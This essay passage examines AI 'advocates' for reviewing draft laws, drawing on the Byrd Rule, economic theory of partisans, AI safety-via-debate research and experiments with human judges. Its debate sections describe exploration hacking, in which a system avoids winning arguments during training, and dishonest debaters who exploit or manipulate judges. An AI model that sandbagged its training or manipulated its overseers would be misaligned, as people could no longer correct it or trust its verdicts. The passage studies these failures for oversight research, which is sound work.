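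*Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how the Italian Senate uses AI to group similar amendments, spot overlaps and flag possible filibusters. An advocate could save attention by grouping its flags in the same way, so that ten objections to ten similar fees became one question.

None of these tools produces arguments against a bill. Palmirani, Bresciani and colleagues surveyed parliaments worldwide for *Report on AI in Parliamentary Context* (2024) and found that most of their uses of AI were "purely assistive".

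### What Estonia's error finder found

The mistake that freed online casinos from tax was already in the news when Ilves built the Estonian tool that Stokel-Walker says flagged it. Parliament had amended the Gambling Tax Act in December 2025. For 2026, the new wording taxed only "skill games" and left out games of chance, which would have cost the state about €2 million a month. SBC News' *Estonia inadvertently abolishes online casino tax* (2026) reports that an opposition politician, Aivar Kokk, disclosed the error to the public broadcaster. Assodigitale credits a gambling company's legal adviser with noticing it first.

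Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, saw the news, gave the act and the amendment to the AI models Claude and Gemini, and asked whether there were any inconsistencies. Both found the error. He then built Apsakaleidja in a few hours and unveiled it on 14 January 2026, as ERR News' *Estonian prime minister recommends parliament use AI to check bills* reports.

Ilves's test suggests that current models can find such an error when someone gives them the right two documents. It is weaker evidence about routine use, because he already knew the documents contained a serious mistake. A better test would mix the faulty amendment with sound ones and count the false alarms.

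The first version of the tool might have missed the error because it read only draft bills, and "skill games" took its meaning from a definition in the existing act, as Focus Gaming News' *Estonia to fix accidental elimination of gambling tax* explains. Such a tool would also miss the scooter ordinance's data rider, since section 40 is not in the draft. But Apsakaleidja also looks for contradictions between a bill and its explanatory memorandum, which might have been enough to catch the error in the casino case.

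Better detection would not necessarily have prevented the mistake, because people had spotted it before the vote. In ERR News' *Finance minister, Eesti 200 MP blame officials for online casino tax mixup*, Tanel Tein, the member of parliament who led the bill, says that a finance ministry comment added "skill games" in September, a correction removed the term in November, and the second-reading version brought it back. Pakosta said that a parliamentary official had alerted the ministry to the error, and that the ministry then wrote it in again. The finance minister, Jürgen Ligi, blamed parliament and said that the bill had skipped the usual rounds of approval.

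An advocate that checked only the September draft could have been right without changing the outcome. To prevent this kind of failure, it would also have to check the final text and flag any deleted phrase that reappeared. Parliament approved a correction in February 2026. SBC News' *Estonia adopts rapid-fire changes to fix iGaming tax loophole* (2026) estimated that around €4 million was at risk, or about two months of the tax.

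### Rules that remove a clause

Removing a rider that an advocate has pointed out still takes a rule or a vote. More than 40 American state constitutions limit bills to a single subject, and courts can strike down laws that break the limit. The scooter ordinance would probably satisfy such a rule even with its riders, because all eight clauses concern rented vehicles.

The rule also gives judges wide discretion, since almost any two measures share a subject if it is described broadly enough. John Matsusaka and Richard Hasen, in *Aggressive Enforcement of the Single Subject Rule* (2010), studied how judges in five states applied it to citizens' ballot initiatives. Where courts enforced the rule aggressively, judges upheld an initiative 83% of the time when their party affiliation suggested they agreed with its policy, and 42% of the time when it suggested they disagreed. An AI advocate that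 applied an equally vague test could be just as biased, and its leanings would be harder to look up than a judge's party.

The US Senate has a more specific test for reconciliation bills, which concern the budget. Opponents cannot filibuster these bills, so a simple majority can pass them, which makes them attractive to anyone with a rider. The Byrd Rule lets senators remove "extraneous" provisions. The Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025) lists several kinds, beginning with provisions that change neither spending nor revenue. Any senator may object to a provision, and the Senate's nonpartisan parliamentarian then rules on it, according to *The Senate's "Byrd Rule" Explained*. If the objection succeeds, the provision comes out and the rest of the bill goes forward. A reviewer lacks this power when a good reform and a rider come in a single vote.

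The parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, has used the rule against both parties. In 2021 she ruled out a Democratic proposal to raise the federal minimum wage. In 2025 she ruled out several Republican policies, including an attempt to end funding for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, as the Tax Policy Center's *The Byrd Rule Snags Tax Bill Offsets* notes. Deseret News (2026) reports that some members of each party responded by calling for her to be fired or overruled. An advocate that regularly blocked its sponsor's clauses could face similar calls, so the sponsor should not be able to replace the advocate.

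Drafters can also revise a rider to pass the relevance test. House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into the 2025 bill, and the Institute for Law & AI considered it clearly incompatible with the Byrd Rule. Senate Republicans then tied the ban to federal broadband money, which gave it a budgetary effect, and the parliamentarian let the revised version stand. The Senate still removed it, 99 to 1, after an amendment forced a separate vote on the ban.

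A majority can even choose the standard its bill is measured against. The Byrd Rule restricts provisions that would increase future deficits, but it does not specify the baseline for measuring those increases. Manhattan Institute's *A Better Byrd Rule* describes how the Republican budget chair picked his party's preferred baseline for the 2025 bill. Republicans then voted down a Democratic attempt to get the parliamentarian's opinion on it. An AI drafter that writes its own purpose clause has a similar advantage.

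Drafters now have an AI tool for passing the Byrd test. In January 2026 the Republican Study Committee, a conservative group in the House, released a budget plan it had prepared with help from its "Byrd Bot". According to a summary of the plan quoted in Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026), the tool will "generate compliant legislative text and preempt Democrat challenges". Deseret News reports that the tool's developers trained it on thousands of Byrd Rule documents. Jodey Arrington, who chairs the House Budget Committee, said members could use it to study why earlier provisions had failed.

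The Byrd Bot could reduce the number of riders if drafters drop the provisions it flags as likely to fail. It could also lead to better-hidden riders, because a drafter can keep rewording a clause until the tool no longer flags it. The same problem would arise with an AI advocate if the drafter could query it before submitting the text. The reviewer could partly avoid this by running the advocate only on the submitted draft.

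### Packages that belong together

Splitting a proposal can also do harm. The scooter ordinance's $50 charge makes sense only if the city builds the bays, and the ordinance's text shows that connection. Often, though, measures are connected only by what voters want. *A Problem with Referendums* (Dean Lacy and Emerson Niou, 2000) shows that when people's views on one measure depend on whether another passes, separate votes can lead to a result that a majority likes less than any of the alternatives.

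Suppose three council members are considering a new clinic and a tax to pay for it. The table shows what each outcome is worth to them.

| Member | Tax and clinic | Neither | Tax only | Clinic only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +6 | 0 | −4 | −8 |
| B | −2 | 0 | −4 | −8 |
| C | +3 | 0 | −4 | +5 |

In a vote on the whole package, A and C approve it. Suppose instead that the council votes on the tax and the clinic separately but at the same time, and each member supports the parts of their favourite outcome. A votes for both, B votes against both, and C, who doesn't mind borrowing, votes only for the clinic. The tax fails 2–1 and the clinic passes 2–1. The city has to run a clinic it cannot pay for, which A and B both consider the worst result.

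The council could avoid this by voting on the tax first. If the tax failed, A would turn against the clinic, and the clinic would fail too. C would expect this and support the tax, so both would pass. The council could also make the clinic measure take effect only if the tax passes. An advocate that recommends splitting a bill should look for such dependencies. It might not find them in the text, because a tax clause and a clinic clause may never refer to each other.

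A clause can also look like a rider when it is part of an honest compromise. *Just How Unorthodox?* (Reynolds and Hanson, 2023) examines the non-spending measures that Congress attached to its omnibus spending bills between 2007 and 2016. It also draws on interviews with ten people, mostly current or former staff, about how Congress assembles these packages. One interview example is the Health Benefits for Miners Act of 2017, which rescued a failing health insurance plan for retired coal miners. Its supporters attached it to a spending package because they found the normal process too difficult. An advocate that tested clauses for relevance would flag it.

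The study gives several reasons to leave such measures in. Of the 235 add-ons Reynolds and Hanson identified, 94% had a counterpart that a member had earlier introduced as a separate bill. Interviewees said that party leaders rarely added a measure without approval from the committee responsible for the subject, and that both parties had to agree to the package. Some of the bigger items were partisan, and one committee aide described them as each side's "price of admission".

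This is only a partial defence of bundling. Reynolds and Hanson did not set out to study legislative riders in the narrower sense, such as limits on how an agency may spend its money, so their sample probably leaves out many of the worst cases. The add-ons also went through fewer hearings and other formal committee steps than important laws of the same period. The evidence that committees examined them carefully in private comes mostly from people who worked in that system.

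Still, the 94% figure suggests that the advocate could sort flags with little effort by looking for earlier versions of each unrelated clause and reporting who introduced them and which committee examined them. Reynolds and Hanson did part of this with plagiarism-detection software that looked for matching runs of six words. Only about 14 of their 235 add-ons had no earlier version, and a reviewer with little time could start with clauses like those. An AI drafter would make the search harder because it can reword an old clause until the software no longer finds a match. An old clause may still be a bad one, so the reviewer also needs to know who asked for it this time and what they offered in return.

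## The theory of opposing advocates

It takes work to find out what a clause does, who asked for it and whom it hurts. A council could give that work to one neutral investigator instead of an opponent. An argument from economics for preferring opponents concerns what makes people search for information, and one from computer science concerns how a weak judge can check a strong debater. Policy review meets only some of the conditions these arguments require.

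### Why one investigator won't search both sides

In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) consider a decision-maker who cannot see how hard an investigator works and can base the investigator's pay only on the final decision. Suppose a city can raise, lower or keep its cap on rental scooters. There may be good evidence for raising the cap and good evidence for lowering it. If both turn up, they cancel out and the cap stays the same. Looking for either kind costs the investigator $1,000 worth of effort and succeeds 30% of the time.

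If the council pays the investigator when the cap stays the same, the investigator can earn the money without searching. So the council has to pay only for a change, say $5,000 for a change in either direction. One search then earns the investigator an average of 0.3 × $5,000 − $1,000 = $500. A second search, for evidence on the other side, raises the chance of a change only to 42%, because two successful searches cancel out. The average profit falls to $100, so the investigator searches only one side.

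The council could get both searches done by offering a reward of at least $8,333, but it would then pay an average of $3,500 for $2,000 worth of effort. If each search succeeded half the time or more, no reward would be large enough. An investigator who can search one side at a time is even harder to motivate, because once the first search has succeeded, a second success could only cancel the reward.

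Now suppose the council hires two partisans and pays one only if the cap goes up and the other only if it goes down. Each is paid when their own search succeeds and the other's fails, which happens 21% of the time. A reward of about $4,762 covers each partisan's effort, so the council pays an average of $2,000 in total for both searches.

A vote on a draft usually has only two outcomes, so any reward that depends on the outcome must favour either adoption or rejection. This makes a neutral investigator even harder to find. The council could instead pay for evidence, whatever the decision. *Partisan Advocates*, an article in the Bulletin of Economic Research, extends the theory to such contracts and concludes that partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents.

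It is less clear how much of this applies to AI. Asking a model to search both sides costs little, and the model needs no compensation for the effort. But training rewards can create incentives as wages do. If a developer trains a drafter on whether users accept its drafts, the drafter is in effect a partisan for adoption, and its own list of drawbacks deserves some suspicion. That is a reason to add a second system with the opposite reward. The theory gives no reason to get that system from another developer, because Dewatripont and Tirole's partisans differ only in what they gain from the decision, not in their blind spots.

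### When opponents bring out the facts

A partisan who finds something inconvenient can keep quiet about it. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked when a decision-maker will learn the facts anyway. They assumed that the parties can withhold evidence but cannot fake it.

With a single interested party, the decision-maker has to be sceptical. Suppose a sponsor will say only that a scheme costs less than $1 million. A sceptical reviewer assumes that it costs almost $1 million, because a sponsor with a much lower figure would have proved it. Sponsors whose schemes cost $600,000 or $700,000 therefore do better to show their estimates. Eventually only sponsors with the highest costs have any reason to stay silent, so the reviewer can infer from a sponsor's silence that the cost is high.

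This reviewer doesn't need an opponent, but does need to know what the sponsor wants and which facts to ask about. The council that received the scooter ordinance probably would not have known that section 40 of the city code let it sell "transport records", so it would have had no reason to find the sponsor's silence about that section suspicious.

An opponent can make up for such ignorance if the two sides' interests conflict enough. Roughly, whenever the reviewer is about to make the wrong decision, someone who prefers the right one must be able to prove the relevant facts. Then even a credulous reviewer eventually makes the right decision. Competition without that conflict may not help. For example, two scooter companies could compete fiercely for the city's permits while both keep quiet about section 40.

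Whether an AI advocate meets the condition depends on how its developer scores it. Suppose the best outcome is to pass the scooter ordinance without clause 8, which brings in section 40. If the advocate gets points only for outright rejection, and rejection is impossible, it gains nothing by mentioning clause 8, because passing the amended ordinance would count as just as much of a defeat as passing the original. An advocate that gets points for each bad clause it removes would raise the issue.

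Language models can invent sources, so the assumption that nobody can fake evidence is also a problem. It holds well enough for anything the reviewer can look up, such as whether Kingsland has a Heavy Industrial district, but fails for a forecast that permit fees will drive operators out of the city, because neither side can prove it before the vote.

### Narrowing a dispute to one line

Debate theory deals with a judge who can check very little of what the two sides claim. Irving and colleagues argue that if both debaters perform as well as possible, such a judge can still settle questions far too hard for the judge to answer alone. The argument borrows from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them.

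Suppose a program H that can answer only easy questions replaces the human judge. On its own, H can solve the problems in the class P. If an AI system can give it a proposed solution to check, H can handle NP, the class of problems whose answers are easy to verify. If a second system can attack the solution, H can settle questions of the form ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), which means that for question q there is a statement x that convinces H whatever reply y the opponent makes. Each further exchange adds another statement and reply to the formula. With enough exchanges, H can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would take an astronomical amount of time.

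The debate stays short because the debaters follow only one branch of the problem. Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers, but the method also works for a budget. Suppose a flood bill has 1,024 spending items. The sponsor's AI claims that they add up to $900 million, when the real total is $960 million. The advocate asks for the total of each half. The two figures must add up to $900 million, so at least one is false, and the advocate picks a half with a false total. They then split that half the same way. After ten splits they are arguing about a single item, which the reviewer can look up. The reviewer has checked ten additions and one line out of 1,024. If the original total had been correct, the sponsor's AI could have defeated any challenge by answering honestly.

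The same narrowing can work on arguments in words. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes two AI systems that disagree about a large software change. They narrow the dispute to one function, then to one step of it, and finally to which version of a library the live system uses. A person can check the version without understanding the rest of the change.

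Irving and colleagues describe these results only as analogies. They assume debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who gets the easy questions right. The debaters must also be able to show the judge the facts in dispute, because nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin stays hidden. A city would therefore have to give both sides access to its code and accounts as well as the draft.

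Reviewing a whole bill would also require a separate debate for each clause, or for each group of connected clauses. In Irving and colleagues' game, a debater who switches to a new argument loses, so one debate can establish that a bill has a fault without listing all its faults. An advocate that had won by objecting to the first of three harmful riders would have no reason to mention the other two.

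### Arguments too tangled to refute

In the budget example, the advocate always knows which half is wrong, but often it would know only that something is wrong. Suppose the sponsor's AI claims that a transport bill will bring $2 billion in benefits, and supports the figure with 400 assumptions. The advocate can tell the figure is absurd because the whole industry is worth less. But each assumption looks reasonable, and neither AI can find the false ones. Under the original rules, the advocate must say which assumption is false, so it guesses. The reviewer finds that assumption plausible, and the sponsor wins.

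Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Beth Barnes described it in 2020, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that it arose on its own in earlier experiments. It undermines the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, since a dishonest debater can win without knowing where the error is. An earlier fix by three of the same researchers required the debaters to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check. For a complicated bill, that would use up most of the time that debate was supposed to save.

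In prover-estimator debate, the prover splits its claim into parts, and the estimator gives each part a probability of being true. The prover must then name a probability that is wrong, say whether it is too high or too low, and defend that objection. If neither side can find a flaw, the estimator wins.

Suppose the sponsor's AI is the prover in the transport case, and the advocate, as the estimator, gives each of the 400 assumptions a 98% chance of being true. If the forecast needs all of them and their errors are independent, its chance of being right is 0.98⁴⁰⁰, or about 0.03%. The advocate no longer has to find the bad assumption, because the sponsor's AI now has to find one whose probability should clearly be higher than 98%.

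But some honest arguments lose as well. If every assumption really has a 99.9% chance of being true, the forecast has a 67% chance of being right, but it is hard to demonstrate that any single assumption has a 99.9% chance rather than 98%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a win only to an honest prover with a *stable* argument, whose conclusion does not depend on small changes in the probabilities of its parts. Their first definition of stability led to an error in the main theorem, which a later revision corrects.

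Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that rejecting unstable arguments errs on the side of safety. That makes sense for training an AI system, where a rejected answer does little harm. But when a council rejects a bill, the old law stays in force. Kingsland had no data-centre rules, which was not clearly safer than having faulty ones.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) lets the opponent object that an argument is unstable. One debater splits a claim into parts. The opponent then either wins the debate by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in those parts, or picks one part to contest.

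Their example is a claim that counts as true if most published papers support it. If a dishonest debater says that two-thirds of the papers do when the true share is at most half, at least a sixth of all the papers must be misreported. That is at least a quarter of the papers the debater relies on, so an opponent who checks one of them at random has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing the lie. Ten such checks would expose it about 94% of the time. If the debater instead claims that 50 papers out of 99 support it, a single misreported paper could reverse the conclusion. The opponent might have to check all 50 to find that paper, so the rules let the opponent win by pointing out that the conclusion could depend on a single paper.

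Li and colleagues' protocol also gives stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. Its guarantees hold for each question, not just on average across many, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only query human judgements, without information about how people reach them.

An AI advocate could use the sensitivity objection almost unchanged. It could show that a scheme loses money if passenger numbers fall 3% below forecast, without having to prove the forecast wrong. But the claim that a 200-clause bill has no riders is as sensitive as the claim about 50 papers, because one rider makes it false. Under these rules the sponsor could never establish it, even for a clean bill. Checking one clause at random would find a single rider only one time in 200. The theory therefore helps least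 with the advocate's most distinctive task, finding riders, which the advocate would have to do by understanding the text.

### What else would have to be true

In their safety-case sketch for an AI research system, Buhl and colleagues say that relying on debate requires showing that training has made the system good at debate, that good debaters mostly give correct answers, that the system stays honest once in use, and that the setting can tolerate its remaining mistakes. They do not think current techniques can support a strong version of this argument.

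A system might fail to become a good debater because of what researchers call exploration hacking, in which it avoids certain winning arguments during training so that training never reinforces them. An advocate could learn never to object to a certain kind of rider this way. Buhl and colleagues have several ideas for detecting the problem but no reliable method, which they call a major gap.

If the judge sees only the last step of a dispute, good debaters might also defend false claims by defining a term differently in different parts of the argument. This is easy to do with laws because so much depends on their definitions. The sponsor of the scooter ordinance could count bicycle charities as "operators" when estimating permit income, then leave them out when arguing that every operator can afford $4,000. Prover-estimator debate does not prevent this, though some older debate rules do by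 letting debaters cross-examine each other.

Some true claims may be hard to defend step by step because people know them only from having seen many cases. An experienced water superintendent may be right that residents will ignore a rule, but lose the argument to an AI system because they can't prove it.

The requirement that mistakes be tolerable is especially hard to meet in lawmaking. Buhl and colleagues want a setting where a few bad decisions can do only a little damage before developers retrain the system. Kingsland's $25 fee would be close to that, because the council can correct it at a later meeting, but a 15-year contract or a new criminal offence would not.

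Debate also depends on its judges. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) treats human answers as possibly containing both noise and systematic mistakes. Asking enough judges the same question averages out the noise, but if they all make the same mistake, it only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026) that a dishonest debater could win by exploiting such mistakes. Carro and colleagues explain that this argument concerns the worst claim a debater can steer the judge towards, so a judge's average accuracy gives little reassurance. Suppose a reviewer reads 99% of budget lines correctly but always misreads figures stated in thousands. The reviewer would do well in most tests, but the sponsor's AI decides how to divide its false total at each split, so it can put the missing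 $60 million in a line that the reviewer will misread. Style can mislead judges too. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) that devices such as jargon and extra length moved human verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them.

Voudouris and colleagues suggest diverse juries as a possible defence. If three judges each err independently 10% of the time, a majority of them is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if all three share a misconception, the vote gives the same wrong answer as one judge would. Council members who have all read the same staff summary may be closer to the second case.

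### An advocate that must always object

Formal debate already includes a side that always attacks. In Li and colleagues' protocol, the second debater contests every claim, true or false, and the theorem guarantees that an honest first debater can win whenever the claim is true. The judge learns whether a claim is true from which debater wins, so someone also has to defend the draft.

If nobody answers the advocate's objections, the reviewer has only those objections to consider. Suppose 30% of drafts are bad. Since the advocate objects to every draft, knowing only that it objected to a particular draft leaves the chance that the draft is bad at 30%.

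The strength of the objection can change that estimate. Suppose the advocate finds a strong objection to 80% of bad drafts and 20% of good ones. A strong objection then raises the chance that the draft is bad to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or 63%. A weak objection lowers it to about 10%, so a draft is probably sound if a capable advocate has tried hard and found only a quibble.

| Advocate and reviewer | Chance draft is bad after a strong objection | After a weak objection |
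|---|---|---|
| Strong objections to 80% of bad drafts, 20% of good ones | 63% | 10% |
| Same, but 60% of good drafts draw objections that look strong | 36% | 18% |
| Less able advocate: strong objections to 30% of bad drafts, 20% of good ones | 39% | 27% |

In the second row, persuasive writing makes weak objections look strong, so the reviewer learns very little from them. In the third, the advocate misses most real problems, so a weak objection gives little reassurance. A reviewer could estimate these rates by running the advocate on sound drafts and on drafts with planted riders. Without those estimates, the reviewer can't know how much weight to give a strong objection from this advocate. The rates would also change if someone paid or trained the advocate to hold back.

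Requiring advocates to oppose a draft also weakens the theory's reason to expect honesty, which depends on debaters choosing their own answers. If the draft is good, an advocate's most effective argument against it may be misleading.

Prover-estimator debate could avoid this problem by having the advocate estimate the probability that each clause is a rider, instead of always arguing for rejection. If it gave every clause a 90% probability, the sponsor could choose an obviously harmless one and win the debate about it. The advocate would do better with honest estimates, so low probabilities for every clause would be evidence that the bill has no riders. But this advocate would no longer oppose every draft, so the reviewer would lose the guarantee of hearing the best case against a good draft.

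### Disputes over values

In Milgrom and Roberts's theory, the right decision is the one a fully informed decision-maker would choose, but seven council members who know all the same facts may each want a different one.

Debate can handle some questions of preference. In Irving and colleagues' example, the choice between Alaska and Bali is partly a matter of taste. Once the debate has dealt with the passport problem, the traveller only has to know which trip they prefer. A debate could similarly help a council member by reducing the scooter ordinance to one comparison, such as whether better parking is worth a record of every customer's trips.

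But the member may not have a settled answer. Someone who has just read about stalkers buying location data may answer differently from someone who has just read about a wheelchair user stuck behind a scooter. Without an answer key, researchers could not tell whether the debaters had misled the member. Commenting on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how experiments could verify the judges' error rate when many of the questions have no source of ground truth. Carro and colleagues left subjective topics out of their experiment for a similar reason. A debate might change people's minds about such topics, but that would not show that they had judged any better.

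Members may also have settled views that conflict. If a council would split 4–3 over selling trip records, the result depends on one member's priorities, much as the claim about 50 papers depends on one paper. Under Li and colleagues' rules, an advocate could defeat any closely contested bill by pointing out that it depends on one member, and existing law would always remain in place. The council should therefore use debate only for the factual parts of a disagreement. Debate between the two systems could settle whether section 40 allows the city to sell the records and which companies might buy them. The members would then vote on whether to allow the sale.

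## Experiments with human judges

Michael and colleagues reported in 2023 that human judges did better with debate than with consultancy when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) found gains in the same setting with AI debaters.

A 300-page bill that nobody has time to read is similar to a hidden text. But council members can look up any line of a short ordinance, and they usually have opinions about the subject beforehand. Researchers have since tested debate on people who already hold a false belief, and on people facing a debater who uses rhetorical tricks.

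### Does an opponent help?

Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 native English speakers online and kept the answers of 507. They first asked each person about a broad topic, such as whether anyone has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They kept the numbers of people with the right and the wrong general belief roughly equal. Each person then judged a pair of specific statements before and after a debate or a consultancy. The 507 people took part in five versions of the experiment, so the main comparison uses only 172 of them. The published percentages imply these counts:

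| | People | Right before | Switched to right | Switched to wrong | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 38 (41.3%) | 19 | 4 | 53 (57.6%) |
| Consultancy | 80 | 41 (51.3%) | 16 | 18 | 39 (48.8%) |

The gain after debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028, meaning a gain this large would be unlikely if debate had no effect). The small fall after consultancy could easily be due to chance.

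Still, 57.6% is a modest score when guessing would get 50%. With 92 people, the margin of error is about ten points in either direction, so this group alone does not show that people who read a debate do better than chance. The group also started unusually low, while the other four started between 50% and 52%, so a debate that just confused people into guessing again would have raised its score towards 50%.

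The judges' changes of answer suggest that debate did more than confuse them. Of the 54 judges who started with the wrong answer, 35% changed it after the debate, but only 11% of the 38 who started with the right answer did. After consultancy, the figures were 41% and 44%, so the consultant moved judges about as easily toward the wrong answer as toward the right one.

Two other groups also read a debate and answered alone before discussing it. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other, though neither gain was significant. Across all three groups, a total of 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This gain of about 10 points is probably a better estimate of the benefit of discussion than the 16 points in the main comparison.

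Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit carries over to related questions. They had 89 people read a debate about one aspect of a topic and then answer a question about another. These people scored 58.4%, which is not significantly different from guessing (p = 1.0 after correction for the number of tests). Carro and colleagues base their claim on how close this score is to the main debate group's 57.6%. But the uncertainty in the difference runs from about −15 to +13 points, so the two groups could differ by a lot. A council should not count on a good debate about clause 5 to make its members better judges of clause 8.

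In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19 as their topic because many people have strong feelings about it. From 650 candidates, they selected 34 judges with mainstream views and 34 who were sceptics. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, on matters such as how well cloth masks work. One copy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, argued that a claim was true and another argued that it was false, both using reference sources. The judge could question them in each of three rounds. The table shows the percentage of right answers before and after the debates.

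| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |

In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate raised the scores of both mainstream and sceptical judges by about seven points. Consultancy lowered the mainstream judges' scores and raised the sceptics' somewhat. The mainstream group's final score was therefore 15.2 points higher after debate than after consultancy, and the paper describes the benefit of debate as largest for that group. Among the sceptics, the difference was only 4.7 points and could be due to chance (p = 0.2).

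Only 68 people took part in the 448 debates and 448 consultancies, so the data provide less independent evidence than the same number of sessions with different people would. Rahman and colleagues also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI judges.

Both experiments therefore point to a real but limited benefit from debate, of roughly seven to ten points, on factual questions with two possible answers. Misinformed people still did worse than the rest after debate. In Carro and colleagues' main debate group, the accuracy of people with the wrong general belief rose from 20% to 44%, still below half.

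### An adviser with no opponent

The consultancy results suggest that an advocate could turn judges against a good draft if the sponsor doesn't reply, since the advocate would be in much the same position as a consultant assigned to the wrong side. In 140 of the consultancies that Rahman and colleagues ran, the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. The judge gave up the right answer in 51% of them. After debates, judges gave up right answers between 12% and 20% of the time, depending on how confident they had been at the start.

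In the earlier example of a +10 reform and a −6 rider, an advocate is useful only if it talks the reviewer out of good reforms in less than 0.6*q* of cases, where *q* is the share of drafts with a rider. If the advocate misleads the reviewer 51% of the time, it is useful only when more than about 85% of drafts have a rider. If a reply from the sponsor cuts that rate to 15%, the threshold falls to 25%. Council members probably know more about a local reform than lay judges know about virology, so both figures may be too pessimistic. Still, a reply takes little effort and could make a large difference.

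A lone adviser can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 after consultancy. It rose less after debate, from 58 to 68, even though accuracy improved.

Rahman and colleagues used the Brier score to measure how well judges' confidence matched their accuracy. The score is the average squared difference between the probability a person gives and the actual outcome. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Judges did slightly better than that after debate (0.231) and worse after consultancy (0.335).

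People who are more confident in their answer after a debate are somewhat more likely to be right. When Carro and colleagues kept only answers given with a confidence of at least 75, accuracy rose from 61% to 74%. A council could ask members how sure they are about each disputed clause and send back the clauses on which most are unsure.

### Voting and discussion

Carro and colleagues report a highest human score of 65.3%, which they calculated by pooling individual answers. They sorted the existing answers of 216 people into 72 groups of three, whose members had read the same debate but never met. They then counted the votes in each group, giving more weight to confident people. Before the debate, the same method gave the right answer 45.8% of the time.

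A simple majority vote scored 62.5% after the debate, so weighting by confidence changed the total by only two groups out of 72. Most of the advantage over a single judge would also be expected from pooling independent votes. If three people are each right 58.6% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 63% of the time. The results support having several reviewers, but they are weak evidence for giving confident ones more weight.

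A group's composition mattered far more than how Carro and colleagues counted its votes. With weighted voting, groups reached 86% when most members had started with the right general belief and 44% when most had started with the wrong one.

Unlike these groups, councils discuss a proposal before they vote. Carro and colleagues had 127 people read a debate and then discuss it in small groups for three to ten minutes. Accuracy changed little, from 63.0% to 62.2%, while confidence rose from 66 to 71. When each person discussed the question with two AI models that took opposite sides, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could also be due to chance.

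A short online chat between strangers is a poor model of a committee that can call the water superintendent to ask about a fee. Still, council members could write down their verdicts on each disputed clause before discussing it. This would take a few minutes and preserve some of the independence that makes voting work.

### Rhetorical tricks

Liu and colleagues tested what happens when one debater uses a style designed to exploit the judge's biases, which is one form of the judge hacking discussed earlier. Each debate was about one of four detective stories with known culprits. Over six turns, one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The 369 participants each judged one debate without reading the story, and earned an extra $0.50 for naming the culprit.

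In most of the debates, one side used one of four techniques: anchoring the judge on information from early in the debate, committing logical fallacies, using jargon or making its arguments longer. The average shift towards that side was 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), so it would win about 59% of otherwise evenly matched debates. That side accused the culprit in some debates and the innocent suspect in others, so the shift was due to its style of argument and not to its being right.

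The estimated effects of single techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for extra length. None was statistically significant alone, so a council would not know which one to guard against. Liu and colleagues also tested the manipulated debates on six AI models, and regenerated any debate unless the trick swayed at least one model and pushed none the other way. Ordinary jargon and padding may therefore have a smaller effect, but a sponsor could screen several defences of a bill the same way before the hearing.

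A bigger limitation is that the opponent never got to respond to the manipulation. To make a manipulated debate, Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's turns and left the other side's as they were in the plain version. So the opponent could not point out a fallacy or translate the jargon, although exposing bad arguments is the main reason to have an opponent. This makes the experiment weaker evidence against debate than the paper's title, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, suggests. The result is more worrying when an advocate's objections go unanswered, because the advocate's style would also go unchallenged.

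The order of speaking seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the order was the same in every version of a story, so this comparison is between two different pairs of stories, and the second pair may have been harder.

The two figures average 52%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. Liu and colleagues had no group that judged the cases without a debate, so we cannot tell from their results whether debate helped.

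Recognizing a trick may help protect a judge from it. About 30% of the judges correctly identified the side with the trick, and they chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. But judges were asked to identify the side after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

People who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other explanations. The cases where physical evidence stood out may have been easier. But an advocate could easily apply the idea by quoting the clause in question, and any section of the city code it relies on, next to each objection.

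### Checking an AI that is usually right

The consultants in these experiments argued for the wrong answer half the time. A drafter with that record would not stay in use for long. If most drafts are sound, a reviewer who approves everything will be right most of the time, so an advocate has to raise the reviewer's accuracy above that level.

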